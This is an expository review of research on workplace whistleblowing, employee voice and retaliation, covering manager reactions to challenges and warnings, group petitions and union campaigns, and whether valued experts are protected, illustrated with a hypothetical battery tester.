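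Embezzlement is the extreme case of wrongdoing that an organization doesn't depend on, because the wrongdoer's gain is the organization's loss. In intermediate cases, the organization depends on the wrongdoer but not on the wrongdoing. According to resource-dependence theory, people who bring in critical resources gain power inside the organization, so a company may protect a star salesman who falsifies his expenses because it needs him. Miceli and Near therefore list dependence on the wrongdoer separately from dependence on the wrongdoing in their later work.

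Experiments with people who handle complaints show that a personal stake affects their judgment, though not always as expected. In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012), Guthrie, Norman and Rose asked heads of internal audit to assess reports of wrongdoing. Some reports alleged that the wrongdoers had exploited substantial weaknesses in the company's controls, which reflected badly on the audit heads. Others alleged that they had got around the controls, which reflected on the audit heads less. The audit heads found the first kind of report less credible but put more resources into investigating it. They may have hoped it was false but worried enough to check. Rose, quoted in the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), wanted an independent third party to judge anonymous allegations,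 so that threats to the judge's own reputation would not influence the verdict.

Neither of these is about retaliation itself. Perry's 1992 study comes closer. He found more hostility toward whistleblowers when the wrongdoing involved the dominant coalition, the group that effectively runs the organization, but these complaints were also more likely to lead to a resolution. Greenwood suggests that the hostility may have forced the whistleblowers to go outside the organization. The Australian finding that whistleblowers fared worse after accusing someone senior to them is consistent with the greater hostility Perry found. But when the people in charge are the wrongdoers, their interests are hard to separate from the organization's, and neither study separates them.

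If only the employee's manager depends on the practice, his superiors have a reason to side with her, and a transfer to another team may end the retaliation. If the whole company depends on it, his superiors have the same reason to silence her as he does, and a new manager would too.

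## How do managers judge employees who raise challenges or warnings?

Managers tend to rate employees who speak up more highly than those who rarely do, but they prefer support to challenge, and suggestions to warnings. Most of the evidence so far has concerned people who reported wrongdoing. Disagreement at work is usually milder, as when someone says a plan won't work or a deadline is too tight, without accusing anyone. Researchers study how this everyday dissent affects performance ratings, managers' willingness to accept an idea, and occasionally dismissals.

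### Challenge and support

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging voice with supportive voice in one field study and two experiments. The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarizes all three.

In the field study of 281 restaurants, store managers answered questions about their own voice, and their supervisors rated their performance. Store managers who reported more challenging voice tended to get worse ratings, and those who reported more supportive voice tended to get better ones.

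The survey questions, which Nieberle and Fladerer reproduce, make this result harder to interpret. Challenging voice meant, for example, challenging the district manager to deal with problems, or suggesting improvements even if others disagreed. Supportive voice meant keeping well informed, getting involved in issues that affect working life and encouraging others to do the same. None of the supportive items mentions defending a policy, or even talking to the district manager. A supervisor could reasonably give a higher rating to someone who does the supportive things, whatever he thinks of dissent.

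In the first experiment, Burris asked 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals to play the manager and read materials in which an employee used either challenging or supportive voice. Participants rated challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs than supportive employees, and were less willing to adopt the challengers' ideas.

In the second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates played the managers of a small bookstore chain that was opening a music department, and each team had to agree on a supply strategy. Team members who used more challenging voice again got lower performance ratings, and the leader was less likely to endorse their suggestions. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013), a news account of Burris's laboratory work, adds that teams often discount challengers even when they point to a better course of action.

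Burris concluded that feeling threatened and doubting the employee's loyalty both help explain the worse reception. An objection can feel like a criticism of whoever made the plan, and it can suggest that the objector isn't committed to the group. But the participants who felt threatened also rated the employee's loyalty and performance, so a general dislike of the employee could have lowered all the ratings.

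NC State's July 2025 press release, *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*, describes two studies of how much power leaders share with employees. In China, 315 pairs of leaders and followers completed three surveys over six weeks. In the United States, 528 adults imagined being a corporate leader and read one of six descriptions of an employee. In both studies, leaders gave less power to challengers, whom they saw as a threat, and more to supporters, who seemed to share their goals. The exception was challengers who also did a lot to help the leader, for example with a heavy workload, because leaders did not find them threatening.

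In *When identification with your group matters*, Nieberle, Schyns and colleagues (2024) surveyed 177 employees and ran experiments with 199 and 528 participants. Leaders were more willing to consult an employee who had spoken up if that employee identified strongly with the work group. Comparison with a neutral description showed that this difference arose mainly because leaders avoided consulting people who seemed weakly attached to the group. An employee who keeps her distance from colleagues may therefore be penalized more than others for raising the same objection.

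### When employee and manager disagree about how much she speaks up

An employee and her manager may disagree about how often she speaks up. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013), in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, compared the views of 7,578 employees of a national restaurant chain with those of their 335 general managers. They then looked at performance ratings and involuntary turnover (when the employer ends the job).

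Employees did well when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. They had worse outcomes when they thought they spoke up more than their managers thought, and better outcomes when the reverse was true.

Part of this pattern would appear even if only the manager's view mattered. Suppose Ruth, the battery tester, and a colleague both rate themselves 6 out of 7 for speaking up, while their manager gives the colleague a 6 and Ruth a 3. If he rewards the voice he notices, Ruth will get the lower performance rating and will also be the one who overestimated, even though her own estimate had no effect. But Burris, Detert and Romney found that neither view alone was enough to explain how voice relates to outcomes, so the disagreement itself seems to matter.

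There are several possible reasons. Ruth may count every warning, while her manager remembers only complaints. She may have grown frustrated that he doesn't listen, and her work may have suffered. Or she may misjudge how she comes across in general, which would hurt her ratings even if she never raised a concern. Only some of these would involve retaliation. The study does show that two people can sincerely give very different accounts of the same history, so when an employee says she warned her employer repeatedly and the employer recalls hardly anything, both may be honest.

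### Suggestions and warnings

Ruth's suggestion of a faster way to log results and her warning about a fire are both challenging voice, but managers may react to them very differently. Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) wrote separate five-item scales for promotive and prohibitive voice. The promotive items include proposing projects that would benefit the unit and making constructive suggestions for reaching its goals. The prohibitive items include speaking up about problems that might cause serious loss, even when others disagree.

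Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, pooled earlier studies and found that promotive voice is associated with better job performance and prohibitive voice with worse. This result fits Liang, Farh and Farh's earlier expectation that prohibitive voice would be riskier for the speaker.

But it doesn't prove that managers punish warnings. Two of the prohibitive items describe speaking up even if it would embarrass others or harm relationships with colleagues, and none of the promotive items do. A high prohibitive score therefore partly measures willingness to upset people. Giving warnings may also be tiring. Nieberle and Fladerer cite two longitudinal studies by Lin and Johnson (2015) in which prohibitive voice left employees more depleted and promotive voice left them less depleted. If exhaustion made their work worse, a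 lower rating could be accurate. People in badly run units also have more to warn about.

Evidence that doesn't rely on performance ratings points the same way. According to Nieberle and Fladerer, managers are more likely to endorse promotive voice (suggestions) than prohibitive voice (warnings). In three studies by Chen and Treviño (2022), co-workers felt tense or worried when a colleague used prohibitive voice to raise an ethical concern, and they gave verbal support only to promotive ethical voice. Luksyte and colleagues (2024) found that co-workers saw people who made suggestions as more ethical, but not people who gave warnings. This is odd, because warning of harm seems to deserve at least as much moral credit as suggesting an improvement.

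Prohibitive voice has received less study, and the findings on it are mixed. Nieberle and Fladerer note that most researchers measure promotive voice even when their theories are about voice in general. Favorable findings about "voice" therefore mostly concern suggestions.

### The evidence that speaking up pays

Much of the evidence is encouraging. Bashshur and Oc report several correlations from meta-analyses, each corrected for flaws in the data. The last column below shows how many of every 100 employees who speak up more than most would be in the top half for performance, assuming voice and performance both follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, the number would be 50.

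| How researchers measured performance | Correlation with voice | In the top half, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by peers, supervisors and employees themselves | 0.59 | 70 |
| Ratings by others only | 0.27 | 59 |
| Objective results, such as productivity | 0.09 (not significant) | 53 |

The first figure probably overstates managers' opinions of employees who speak up, because people who think well of themselves may claim both to speak up and to perform well. The second figure is a better guide to those opinions and is still clearly positive.

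The difference between ratings and objective results has two plausible explanations. Managers may give employees credit for speaking up itself, beyond what they produce. Or productivity figures may leave out much of the value of a good idea, which often helps other people do their jobs. Neither explanation suggests that managers generally punish people for speaking up.

Some of the correlation may arise because good workers speak up more. In the meta-analysis by Chamberlin and colleagues, voice in general correlated moderately with job performance, but the correlation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for task performance.

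Experiments can avoid that problem. According to Nieberle and Fladerer, Podsakoff and colleagues (2011) found that job applicants who mentioned speaking up in the past got higher evaluations and salary recommendations. Weiss and Morrison (2019) found that co-workers gave higher status to people who spoke up than to people who stayed silent, because those who spoke up seemed assertive and concerned for others.

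Evidence on careers is less encouraging. Bashshur and Oc describe a 2001 study in which Seibert, Kraimer and Crant expected employees who spoke up to advance faster, but found the opposite for promotions and salary. They suggested that people who point out problems without offering solutions may damage their working relationships, which may in turn hurt their ratings. A 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, which Nieberle and Fladerer cite, found no relationship between voice and career growth.

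Speaking up can have unpleasant results even when managers like the idea. Employees whose managers endorsed their ideas felt that co-workers envied them, according to Huai and colleagues (2024). Newton and colleagues (2024) found that managers sometimes respond to an idea by making the employee who raised it carry it out, which can leave that person overloaded and sorry to have spoken up.

### How both results can be true

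Much of the conflict between Burris's results and the positive correlations comes from a difference in who is being compared. In Burris's first experiment, participants compared challengers with supporters, whereas the meta-analyses compare people who speak up more with people who speak up less. Suppose a manager would give Ruth 6 out of 7 if she praised the test plan, 5 if she questioned it and 4 if she said nothing. A researcher who compares challenge with support would find that questioning the plan lowers her rating by a point, while one who compares challenge with silence would find that it raises her rating by a point.

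That can't explain everything, because store managers in Burris's field study got worse ratings the more challenging voice they reported. This result may depend on who measured the voice. The store managers described their own behavior, and employees who overestimate their voice tend to do badly. When a manager rates an employee's voice, he partly rates its quality, because the usual scales measure "constructive" suggestions. Nieberle and Fladerer warn that a manager who already likes an employee will see what she says as more constructive. He will probably also rate her performance more highly, so the two ratings will rise together.

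The target of the objection probably matters too. In a typical experiment on threat, a manager proposes a plan, and an employee criticizes it and offers another. Nieberle and Fladerer suggest that the manager may feel threatened by the personal part of this exchange rather than by the disagreement about the task. A manager may therefore feel more threatened when told that his own test plan is dangerous than when told that a supplier's batteries are, even if the risk of fire is the same.

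My reading of all this would be too generous if it left the impression that warnings are safe.

The evidence that managers think well of employees who speak up mostly concerns suggestions. The findings are least favorable for an employee who tells her manager that his own plan could hurt someone.

### When managers react badly

Nieberle and Fladerer report that, in a study by Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), managers with little confidence in their own ability to lead were less likely to ask employees for their opinions because they felt defensive. Nieberle and Fladerer also cite the study as an example of managers disparaging people who speak up.

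But UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research in which confident managers often sought feedback even less than insecure ones, because they felt they were already on the right path. The effect reversed when they considered someone else's perspective. These findings are compatible if insecure managers avoid input because it hurts and confident ones because they see no need for it.

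Managers may also avoid input because they can't act on it. UNC Executive Development argues that many managers lack the authority to do so, or face short-term demands that leave no time for change. If Ruth's manager can't move the test date, her warning gives him a problem he can't solve, and he may blame her for it even if it doesn't threaten his ego. Managers are also more likely to endorse ideas that are important and easy to carry out, so a request to cancel a major test is less likely to win their support.

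The advice on tone seems contradictory. In *Say it as it is*, Lam and colleagues (2019) used an experiment and two field studies to test whether employees do better with explicit proposals or with hints and questions. Nieberle and Fladerer report that directness made endorsement more likely by making the message clearer. But they also describe a 2024 study in which managers endorsed ideas more readily when employees phrased them as questions. One way to follow both findings is to be exact about the problem and leave the decision open. Ruth could say which battery pack might catch fire and why, then ask whether the test could run after the technicians have left.

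Timing is a particular problem for warnings. A 2012 study by Whiting and colleagues, as described by Bashshur and Oc, found that voice improves ratings more when it comes early. Lee and Farh (2019) similarly found that people seemed more influential if they spoke while a team was generating ideas than if they waited until it was carrying them out. But employees can't warn about a test result they don't have yet. Much of the evidence for a warning arrives when the plan is nearly finished and people are committed to it, so some employees will seem obstructive through no fault of their own.

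Whiting and colleagues also found that voice improves ratings more when it includes a solution, when the speaker is trustworthy and knows the subject, and when the organization encourages speaking up. But Burris and colleagues (2022) found that managers responded less well to messages that mixed concerns with suggestions than to messages containing only one, because mixed messages took more effort to process. It might help to state the concern first and discuss solutions separately, though the study doesn't establish that. Requiring employees to always bring a solution would be worse, since some people who notice a danger don't know how to remove it.

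The setting matters as well, since managers find objections more threatening in public than in private.

### Telling the boss or going around him

An employee whose manager reacts badly can take her idea to someone else. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) examined whom employees speak up to and whether it helps. They first collected accounts of speaking up from 117 managers and professionals. These people usually went to their own boss, because the boss could make a decision or release resources. They took broader issues to managers elsewhere, and prepared more carefully before doing so. Where the order of conversations was clear, they had already discussed the issue with someone else in 70 percent of the cases they took to managers elsewhere, compared with 46 percent of those they took to their own boss.

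Detert and colleagues then mapped who spoke up to whom among 801 employees in 93 credit union branches. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance. The table shows how each pattern of voice predicted those ratings, with the other patterns and several features of the branch held constant. The last column is the coefficient multiplied by one standard deviation of that pattern, which is roughly the difference between a typical branch and a fairly high one. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.97 points.

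| Pattern of voice | Coefficient | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Branch's own staff to their manager | 0.20 | +0.42 |
| Staff of other branches to this manager | 0.12 | +0.34 |
| Among co-workers, density | −1.57 | −0.24 |
| Among co-workers, concentration on a few people | −1.51 | −0.29 |
| Branch's own staff to managers of other branches | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 |

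Branches did better when people spoke to a manager who could act, and worse when they mostly spoke to one another. Detert and colleagues found no evidence for their prediction that a branch would suffer when its staff took ideas to other managers. INFORMS's *Speaking Up and Getting Results* (2023) reports a similar result from later research by Burris and colleagues. Speaking to someone with authority and resources was associated with a 12 to 15 percent increase in implemented ideas and subsequent sales performance, while speaking to peers was associated with a 10 percent decrease.

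These studies show where ideas are useful, but not what happens to the people who raise them. The credit union survey also asked only about ideas and proposals for goals such as attracting business and improving customer satisfaction, so it provides little evidence about warnings. Yang and colleagues (2021), whom Nieberle and Fladerer cite, found that managers felt more threatened by employees who skipped levels of the hierarchy, and liked them less, so Ruth's best route for preventing a fire may hurt her next appraisal.

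### Is a cooler appraisal retaliation?

A lower performance rating, unlike a rejected idea, can affect Ruth's pay and promotion. The rating meets the three-part definition of retaliation if her manager would have rated her higher had she kept quiet, even if he believes she has become less loyal or less competent.

But taken literally, that definition also covers a manager who marks Ruth down because her warning was careless and wrong. Few people would call that retaliation, since judgment is part of a tester's job. A fairer test is whether he would have marked down an equally careless argument in favor of his plan. If he wouldn't have, he is penalizing dissent.

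By this standard, Burris's experiments show a bias that could produce retaliation, but they don't show how often it does. Participants rated challengers below supporters, but the experiments had no silent employee for comparison, so part of that gap could be a reward for agreeing. Rewarding employees who agree is unfair to everyone else, including those who stay silent, but it isn't retaliation against those who object. The same uncertainty applies to the reduced power in the 2025 studies. If a manager took decisions away from Ruth because she objected, that would be informal marginalization, but it wouldn't be if he gave more decisions to a colleague who agreed with him.

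In a real workplace, a drop in Ruth's rating from "excellent" to "good" after she gives a warning is suspicious if her work hasn't changed. But the drop is small enough that she may never challenge it, and a manager who feels threatened can lower her rating without noticing his own motive.

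## Is a group that speaks up treated better or worse than an individual?

The evidence doesn't settle whether employers treat a group better or worse than one employee who raises the same objection. Support from colleagues seems to make an idea more credible. But managers are less receptive to ideas raised in public, and employers who face a union drive sometimes fire the people behind it. These findings can all be true because a group usually acts differently from a lone employee in several ways, as well as being larger.

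### What a group adds

A group that speaks up tends to have more people, publicity, and organization than an individual, and to make a demand instead of a suggestion. Ruth, the battery tester, could add any one of these without the others. Suppose she has told her manager privately that the endurance test could start a fire. She could go back privately and say that six other testers agree with her. She could instead raise the risk alone at a company-wide meeting, which adds publicity but no people. The testers could choose a spokesperson and meet every week, which creates an organization that may outlast the fire question. Or Ruth could stop recommending a postponement and say that she won't run the test without one.

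A typical open letter combines many signatures, newspaper coverage, a mailing list and an ultimatum. If the signatories then fare badly, it is hard to tell which of these the employer objected to.

Employees often organize only after private requests have failed, so petitioners are more likely than people who complained alone to be facing a manager who has already said no. This also makes it hard to compare how the two are treated. External reporting poses the same problem because it often follows a conflict inside the organization.

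### The case for safety in numbers

In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the economists Freeman and Medoff made the classic argument that a worker who complains alone risks dismissal and has little reason to take that risk, because any improvement she wins will mostly benefit other people. A union helps with both problems. But a union also has staff, money and a contract, so their argument is about organization at least as much as numbers.

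A warning can also be more believable when more people give it. Suppose Ruth's manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the test is dangerous, and that a tester is three times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real. After one warning, he should raise the chance to 25 percent. After three independent warnings, he should raise it to 75 percent, because each one triples the odds. If the other two testers haven't looked at the data and are just trusting Ruth, their warnings should barely move him from 25 percent. A manager may therefore have decent grounds for discounting a letter with hundreds of signatures if its organizers worked hard to collect them.

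The last reason to expect better treatment for a group is that it is harder to punish, because a whole test department is harder to replace than one tester. A manager angered by a letter with many names also has no obvious person to blame, at least if he can't tell who wrote it.

### The case for a harsher response

Turning down one employee is an ordinary decision for a manager. When thirty employees object together, managers may feel that their right to decide is being challenged, worry that giving way will encourage the group to do it again, and suspect that it is an organized faction with other aims. Cheung and Liu suggest in *How Should We Speak* that supervisors may see group objections as a collective lack of sportsmanship and become more defensive.

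Cheung and Liu also cite older research on persuasion that may explain when speaking up as a group helps. People who mildly disagree with a majority tend to adopt its view, but people resist attempts to change their strong beliefs. If this explanation is right, six colleagues might persuade a manager who has doubts about the test, but only irritate one who has staked his reputation on it.

The formula introduced earlier for when retaliation pays, *L* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *C*, shows how a group can be safer than an individual while its leader is not. Suppose a postponement would cost Ruth's company $2 million, and a letter from her and 30 colleagues has a 70 percent chance of forcing one. Firing all 31 would reduce that chance to zero and save $1.4 million on average, but replacing the department would cost $3 million. Firing only Ruth might cost $200,000 and reduce the chance to 50 percent,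 which would save $400,000 on average, so the company would gain by firing her and keeping everyone else.

That result depends on how her colleagues react. If firing Ruth angers them so much that the chance of a postponement rises to 80 percent, the company loses $200,000 on average, plus the cost of replacing her. A group therefore protects its leader only if the employer expects the others to stand by her.

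Punishing one person may quiet others. In *Speaking Up in Groups*, Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 work groups of engineers at a chemical company in India. Group leaders reported more speaking up by engineers whose groups shared a belief that it was safe and worth the effort, even after the researchers accounted for how satisfied each engineer was and how strongly each identified with the group. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that such beliefs come partly from memorable events, such as seeing a member chastised for speaking up. Their phrase "group voice climate" refers to individuals speaking up within a group, not to a group speaking together.

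### What experiments and workplace studies have found

Cheung and Liu ran an experiment that varied how many people a speaker spoke for and kept almost everything else the same. They asked 99 undergraduates to imagine being a manager in two situations. In one, a transportation company is about to introduce new bus routes. In the other, a student committee is about to ban bags at a charity dance marathon. At the final meeting, somebody raises either a suggestion (promotive voice) or a concern (prohibitive voice). He speaks either for himself alone or for himself and "several" colleagues. The students then rated the idea, how much they liked the speaker and how well he performed.

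Speaking for colleagues didn't help. In the bus scenario, students were slightly less willing to endorse the idea when the speaker mentioned colleagues (5.43 out of 7, against 5.62), but the difference wasn't significant by the usual standard. The other five comparisons showed no clear difference. The effect of mentioning colleagues also didn't depend on whether the speaker made a suggestion or raised a concern.

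This experiment is very weak evidence. With about 50 students on each side of a comparison, it would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on the scale, about half the time. It also made six comparisons between individual and group voice. If these were independent and the number of people speaking up had no effect, there would still be about a 32 percent chance that at least one comparison would look as strong as the bus result.

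The write-up also appears to contain copying errors. In the dance marathon scenario, the average ratings for liking and performance are identical to two decimal places, as are their standard deviations. The "group" was one man who mentioned some colleagues. Nobody signed anything, made a demand or threatened to refuse work, and the participants had no authority to lose.

The evidence on publicity is clearer. *Keeping It Between Us* (Isaakyan et al., 2021) found that managers were less willing to endorse ideas that employees raised in public than in private. One person speaking in a full meeting can produce this effect, so it comes from having an audience rather than from speaking up as a group. A group that talks to the manager privately might avoid it. However, the finding is about whether managers accept an idea, not whether they punish anyone for raising it.

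Research on amplification is more encouraging for people with allies. A colleague amplifies an idea by publicly endorsing it and crediting the person who had it. Bain, Kreps and colleagues (2021) found, in two experiments and a field study, that this raised the status of both people. It helped people who framed their ideas as warnings as much as those who framed them as improvements, even though warnings usually get a worse reception. People also rated the same idea as better when someone had amplified it, according to the Mendoza College of Business. The three studies had more than 2,760 participants in the United States, so they are much stronger evidence than the experiment with 99 students.

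Amplification is also public, but this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that managers dislike public voice. Bain and colleagues set out to study how peers respond, and an objection could raise Ruth's standing with the other testers while making her manager feel cornered. Endorsing one colleague's idea is also much milder than signing a joint demand.

Colleagues can also help an idea survive over a longer period. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, followed a healthcare team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members raised with people above them. Most were rejected at first, but 49 of the 208 (24 percent) were eventually put into practice after an apparent rejection, and the study describes how teammates helped such ideas survive. A group can speak up this way without a confrontation, because different people can return to the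 idea at different times and nobody has to issue a demand. However, the study covers a single team and tracks what happened to the ideas, not to the people who raised them. The process may also be too slow for someone worried about a test next month.

*Voice is not enough*, by Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, calls theory about what happens between speaking up and its results "nascent". That seems fair. These studies suggest that support from colleagues helps an idea and that an audience can hurt it, but they give little evidence on whether a manager is more or less likely to punish a group than an individual.

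### What employers do when workers try to unionize

Researchers know much more about punishment during union campaigns, where workers act together, usually openly, and make demands through an organization. In the United States, workers at most private companies can vote on whether to unionize, in elections run by the National Labor Relations Board. It is illegal to fire someone for supporting the union.

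Researchers have measured firings in three ways. For *No Holds Barred* (2009), Bronfenbrenner asked the lead union organizers of 562 campaigns what the employer had done. The campaigns came from a random sample of 1,004 elections, all in workplaces with at least 50 eligible voters. *In Solidarity* (Bronfenbrenner, 2022) gave Congress preliminary results from a newer survey covering 286 elections.

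The Economic Policy Institute's *Unlawful* (2019) counts formal charges of illegal firing. For each of 3,620 union elections and election petitions, the researchers looked for charges against an employer with the same name in the same city. *Dropping the Ax* (Schmitt and Zipperer, 2009) starts from National Labor Relations Board records of cases in which a fired worker was offered reinstatement through a ruling or settlement.

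| Source | Years | Evidence of firing | Share of elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronfenbrenner | 1999–2003 | Organizers' accounts | 34% |
| Schmitt and Zipperer | 2001–2007 | Offers of reinstatement | 26% |
| Economic Policy Institute | 2016–2017 | Formal charges | 20–30% |
| Bronfenbrenner | 2016–2021 | Organizers' accounts | 14% |

The range for the Economic Policy Institute depends on how broadly one defines a charge of illegal firing.

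Each of these measures has serious problems. Union organizers are a party to the dispute and may describe a deserved dismissal as retaliation. Bronfenbrenner replies that documents and rulings have repeatedly confirmed what organizers told her, and that employers are unlikely to admit in a survey that they broke the law. *Organized Labor Concedes*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out that she is a former union organizer and that union-backed groups published her 2009 study. It also argues that the study's own figures show employers rarely threaten to fire workers who want a union.

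Charges are only allegations. In the documents that Bronfenbrenner collected for 1999 to 2003, 32 percent of the allegations of illegal firing ended in a settlement or a ruling at least partly in the worker's favor. The Board found no merit in 36 percent, and unions withdrew another 27 percent before the Board decided. Some of the withdrawn charges were probably valid, since a case could take years and a worker who won usually got only a few thousand dollars in back pay. Matching charges to elections by employer and city may also include firings unrelated to the union drive.

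Schmitt and Zipperer had to estimate what share of reinstatement cases came from union campaigns, and they followed earlier researchers in assuming 51 percent. Assumptions like this greatly affect the results. For 1980, one method gives an estimate that employers illegally fired one in 20 union supporters, while another gives one in 63 from the same data.

The sources also disagree about whether firings have become more or less common. Organizers' accounts suggest that firings became less than half as common between 1999–2003 and 2016–2021, but charges suggest an increase. In workplaces with at least 50 eligible voters, the share of elections with a firing charge rose from 17 percent in Bronfenbrenner's earlier sample to at least 27 percent in the Economic Policy Institute's.

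Bronfenbrenner attributes the drop in harsh tactics to unions' move into sectors such as nonprofits and the media, where customers and the community can pressure employers. The share of employers who didn't oppose the union at all rose from 3 to 13 percent, but this explains only a small part of the fall in firings, because even among employers who did campaign against the union, just 16 percent fired activists. Some of the fall may come from a change in the mix of employers who campaigned, and some may be chance or a difference between the samples.

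The Economic Policy Institute's figures offer weak support for the idea that workers are safer in larger groups. Employers faced a charge in 35.5 percent of elections with ten or fewer eligible voters and 54.4 percent of completed elections with more than 60. If each additional worker brought the same independent risk of a charge, the figure for the larger workplaces would be over 90 percent, so the risk per worker seems lower in a larger group. However, many of these charges concern matters such as refusing to bargain, which don't single out individual workers.

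None of this research compares workers who acted together with workers who asked for the same things on their own. It shows that acting together doesn't reliably protect people, but not that they would have been safer acting alone.

### Why a letter about safety may be different

A union asks for lasting power over pay and working conditions, while employees who sign a safety letter may ask for one decision. An employer could strongly dislike the letter and still find it easier to tolerate than a union.

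A union campaign also ends in a vote. Frightening a few undecided workers can change the result, so an employer gains from firing an activist publicly. An open letter, by contrast, already has its signatures when it is published. Firing a signatory might discourage the next letter, but it can't undo this one, and it may draw more attention to the original complaint.

Employers facing a union also have professional help. They hired consultants in 65 percent of the elections in Bronfenbrenner's newer survey, and the Economic Policy Institute estimates that employers spend nearly $340 million a year on advice about avoiding unions. Most companies that receive a letter about product safety probably improvise, which could make their response milder or more erratic.

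Other differences could make the response to a safety letter harsher. Workers can ask for a union without accusing anyone, whereas employees who write that a product is dangerous imply that particular people made a bad or even reckless decision. Their letter may also threaten the company's main source of income. US law protects support for a union more clearly than it protects a group objection to a product that doesn't affect the employees' own working conditions.

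Evidence from union campaigns may also be a poor guide to how employers would treat a small group of specialists, because many campaigns involve workers whom the employer can replace fairly quickly.

### Organizers and signatories

The most widely quoted figure on the risk to leaders comes from Schmitt and Zipperer, who estimated that employers illegally fire about one in five union organizers and activists. The estimate rests partly on an assumption. From their data, they estimated that employers illegally fired about 2.3 percent of all pro-union workers in 2007 campaigns. They then assumed that activists make up 10 percent of pro-union workers and account for all the firings, which gives activists a 23 percent risk and everyone else none.

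The result changes a lot if employers aim less carefully:

| Share of firings that hit activists | Risk to an activist | Risk to another supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% (no targeting) | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The figure can't be used as evidence that employers target organizers, because it is based on the assumption that they do. Schmitt and Zipperer's estimate of the overall risk also falls to 1.8 percent when they allow for campaigns that seek recognition without an election.

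Bronfenbrenner's surveys are somewhat more informative. Employers who fired activists fired an average of 2.6 in the earlier period and 3.7 in the later one. Every workplace in the earlier sample had at least 50 eligible voters, so 2.6 firings is at most about 5 percent of the workforce. This looks like selective punishment. But the surveys counted only fired activists, not all fired supporters, and an organizer might well call anyone who lost her job an activist.

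Employers also try to identify the leaders. In the earlier survey, organizers reported that employers had tried to infiltrate the organizing committee in 28 percent of campaigns and had questioned workers about their union activity in 64 percent. In 11 percent of campaigns, employers promoted pro-union activists rather than punishing them, perhaps to win them over or to remove them from the group that could vote.

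Employers can respond unpredictably to a group, as one of Bronfenbrenner's cases shows. After Rugby Manufacturing learned of a union drive, it had supervisors start conversations with employees to find out what they thought, and record the results on a chart. It offered the leading activist a promotion, which he turned down. It also fired two employees, laid off 16, and refused to recall 15 of those it had laid off. The union lost the election 48 to 31.

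More than two years later, after a judge upheld every charge except one of the two firings, Rugby had to offer 16 workers their jobs back and pay them a total of over $217,000. Only one returned, and most of the others had left town to find work. Rugby had tried to buy off the most prominent leader, while a group equal to about a fifth of the voters lost their jobs.

Less visible supporters can suffer in other ways. Employers threatened to close all or part of the workplace in 57 percent of the earlier campaigns and 39 percent of the later ones, and a closure would affect everyone, including people who opposed the union. The surveys also miss most informal marginalization. If a manager quietly stops giving good projects to people who signed a petition, organizers may never hear about it.

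Organizers are therefore probably more likely to be dismissed than people who only sign, though this isn't well established, and signing still carries risk. To measure the difference, a researcher could record who organized and who signed a number of petitions, then follow their careers and those of colleagues who agreed with the petitions but didn't sign.

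## Are scarce and highly valued experts protected from retaliation?

Experts probably have some protection from dismissal if their employer would struggle without their particular work. Demand from other employers makes it easier for them to leave, but doesn't necessarily make their own employer more tolerant. There is little direct evidence. The best-known study of valued whistleblowers found that they suffered more retaliation than others, but it measured their value crudely.

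### The argument for protection

Near and Miceli gave three reasons for their prediction that an organization would be slower to punish a whistleblower it depends on:

- She is critical to operations or hard to replace, so the organization loses a lot if she goes.
- She can leave and take valuable knowledge and experience with her.
- People tend to believe her. Leaders may fear that the public will take her side, and may decide to fix the problem instead.

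All of this raises *C*, the cost of retaliating, in the earlier formula for when retaliation is worthwhile, *L* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *C*. But a high cost deters a manager only if he knows about it, and Ruth's manager may not know how long it would take to find another battery tester.

Experts who think they are safe may also fight harder. Near and Miceli describe a 1983 laboratory study in which participants played employees who were treated unfairly. Those told their position was critical to the organization were more likely to fight back, though only by less legitimate means, such as working slowly. These participants had other advantages too, so the study can't isolate the effect of holding a critical position. If real experts behave the same way, they may get into worse conflicts than other employees, which would offset some of their protection.

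### The argument against

An expert's credibility also gives the organization more reason to silence her. Suppose a postponement would cost Ruth's company $20 million. A warning from a new tester has a 5 percent chance of forcing one, while a warning from the company's leading battery scientist has a 40 percent chance. Silencing the tester completely would save $1 million on average, and silencing the scientist would save $8 million.

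The company could also try to discredit the scientist, for example by suggesting that she has a grudge or is speaking outside her field. It has more reason to do this if people are likely to believe her.

Managers may also expect the most loyalty from the people they have rewarded most. If so, an objection from a valued employee could seem more disloyal, and anger them more, than the same objection from someone they hardly know. This is plausible, but it goes beyond what Sumanth and colleagues proposed about anger and retaliation.

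### The 1982 study of valued whistleblowers

The main evidence against the protection argument comes from Parmerlee and colleagues. They surveyed people who had filed complaints of unfair employment discrimination, asking about the retaliation that followed. Near and Miceli describe the sample as complainants in sex discrimination cases. Organizations were more likely to retaliate against complainants whose age, experience or education made them valuable.

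People who cite the study for this result report it correctly, but the result is weak evidence about experts. Age, experience and education are rough signs of an employee's value, and none shows whether the employer needed that person's work. A company may have twenty engineers with the same degree and years of service. Near, who co-wrote the study, later acknowledged that its measures were crude and its results mixed.

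The kind of complaint matters too. A battery scientist's training makes her more believable when she warns about a battery, but it doesn't make her an authority on whether her employer discriminates against women. Educated and experienced employees may also recognize subtle retaliation more quickly, which would raise the rate of retaliation they report.

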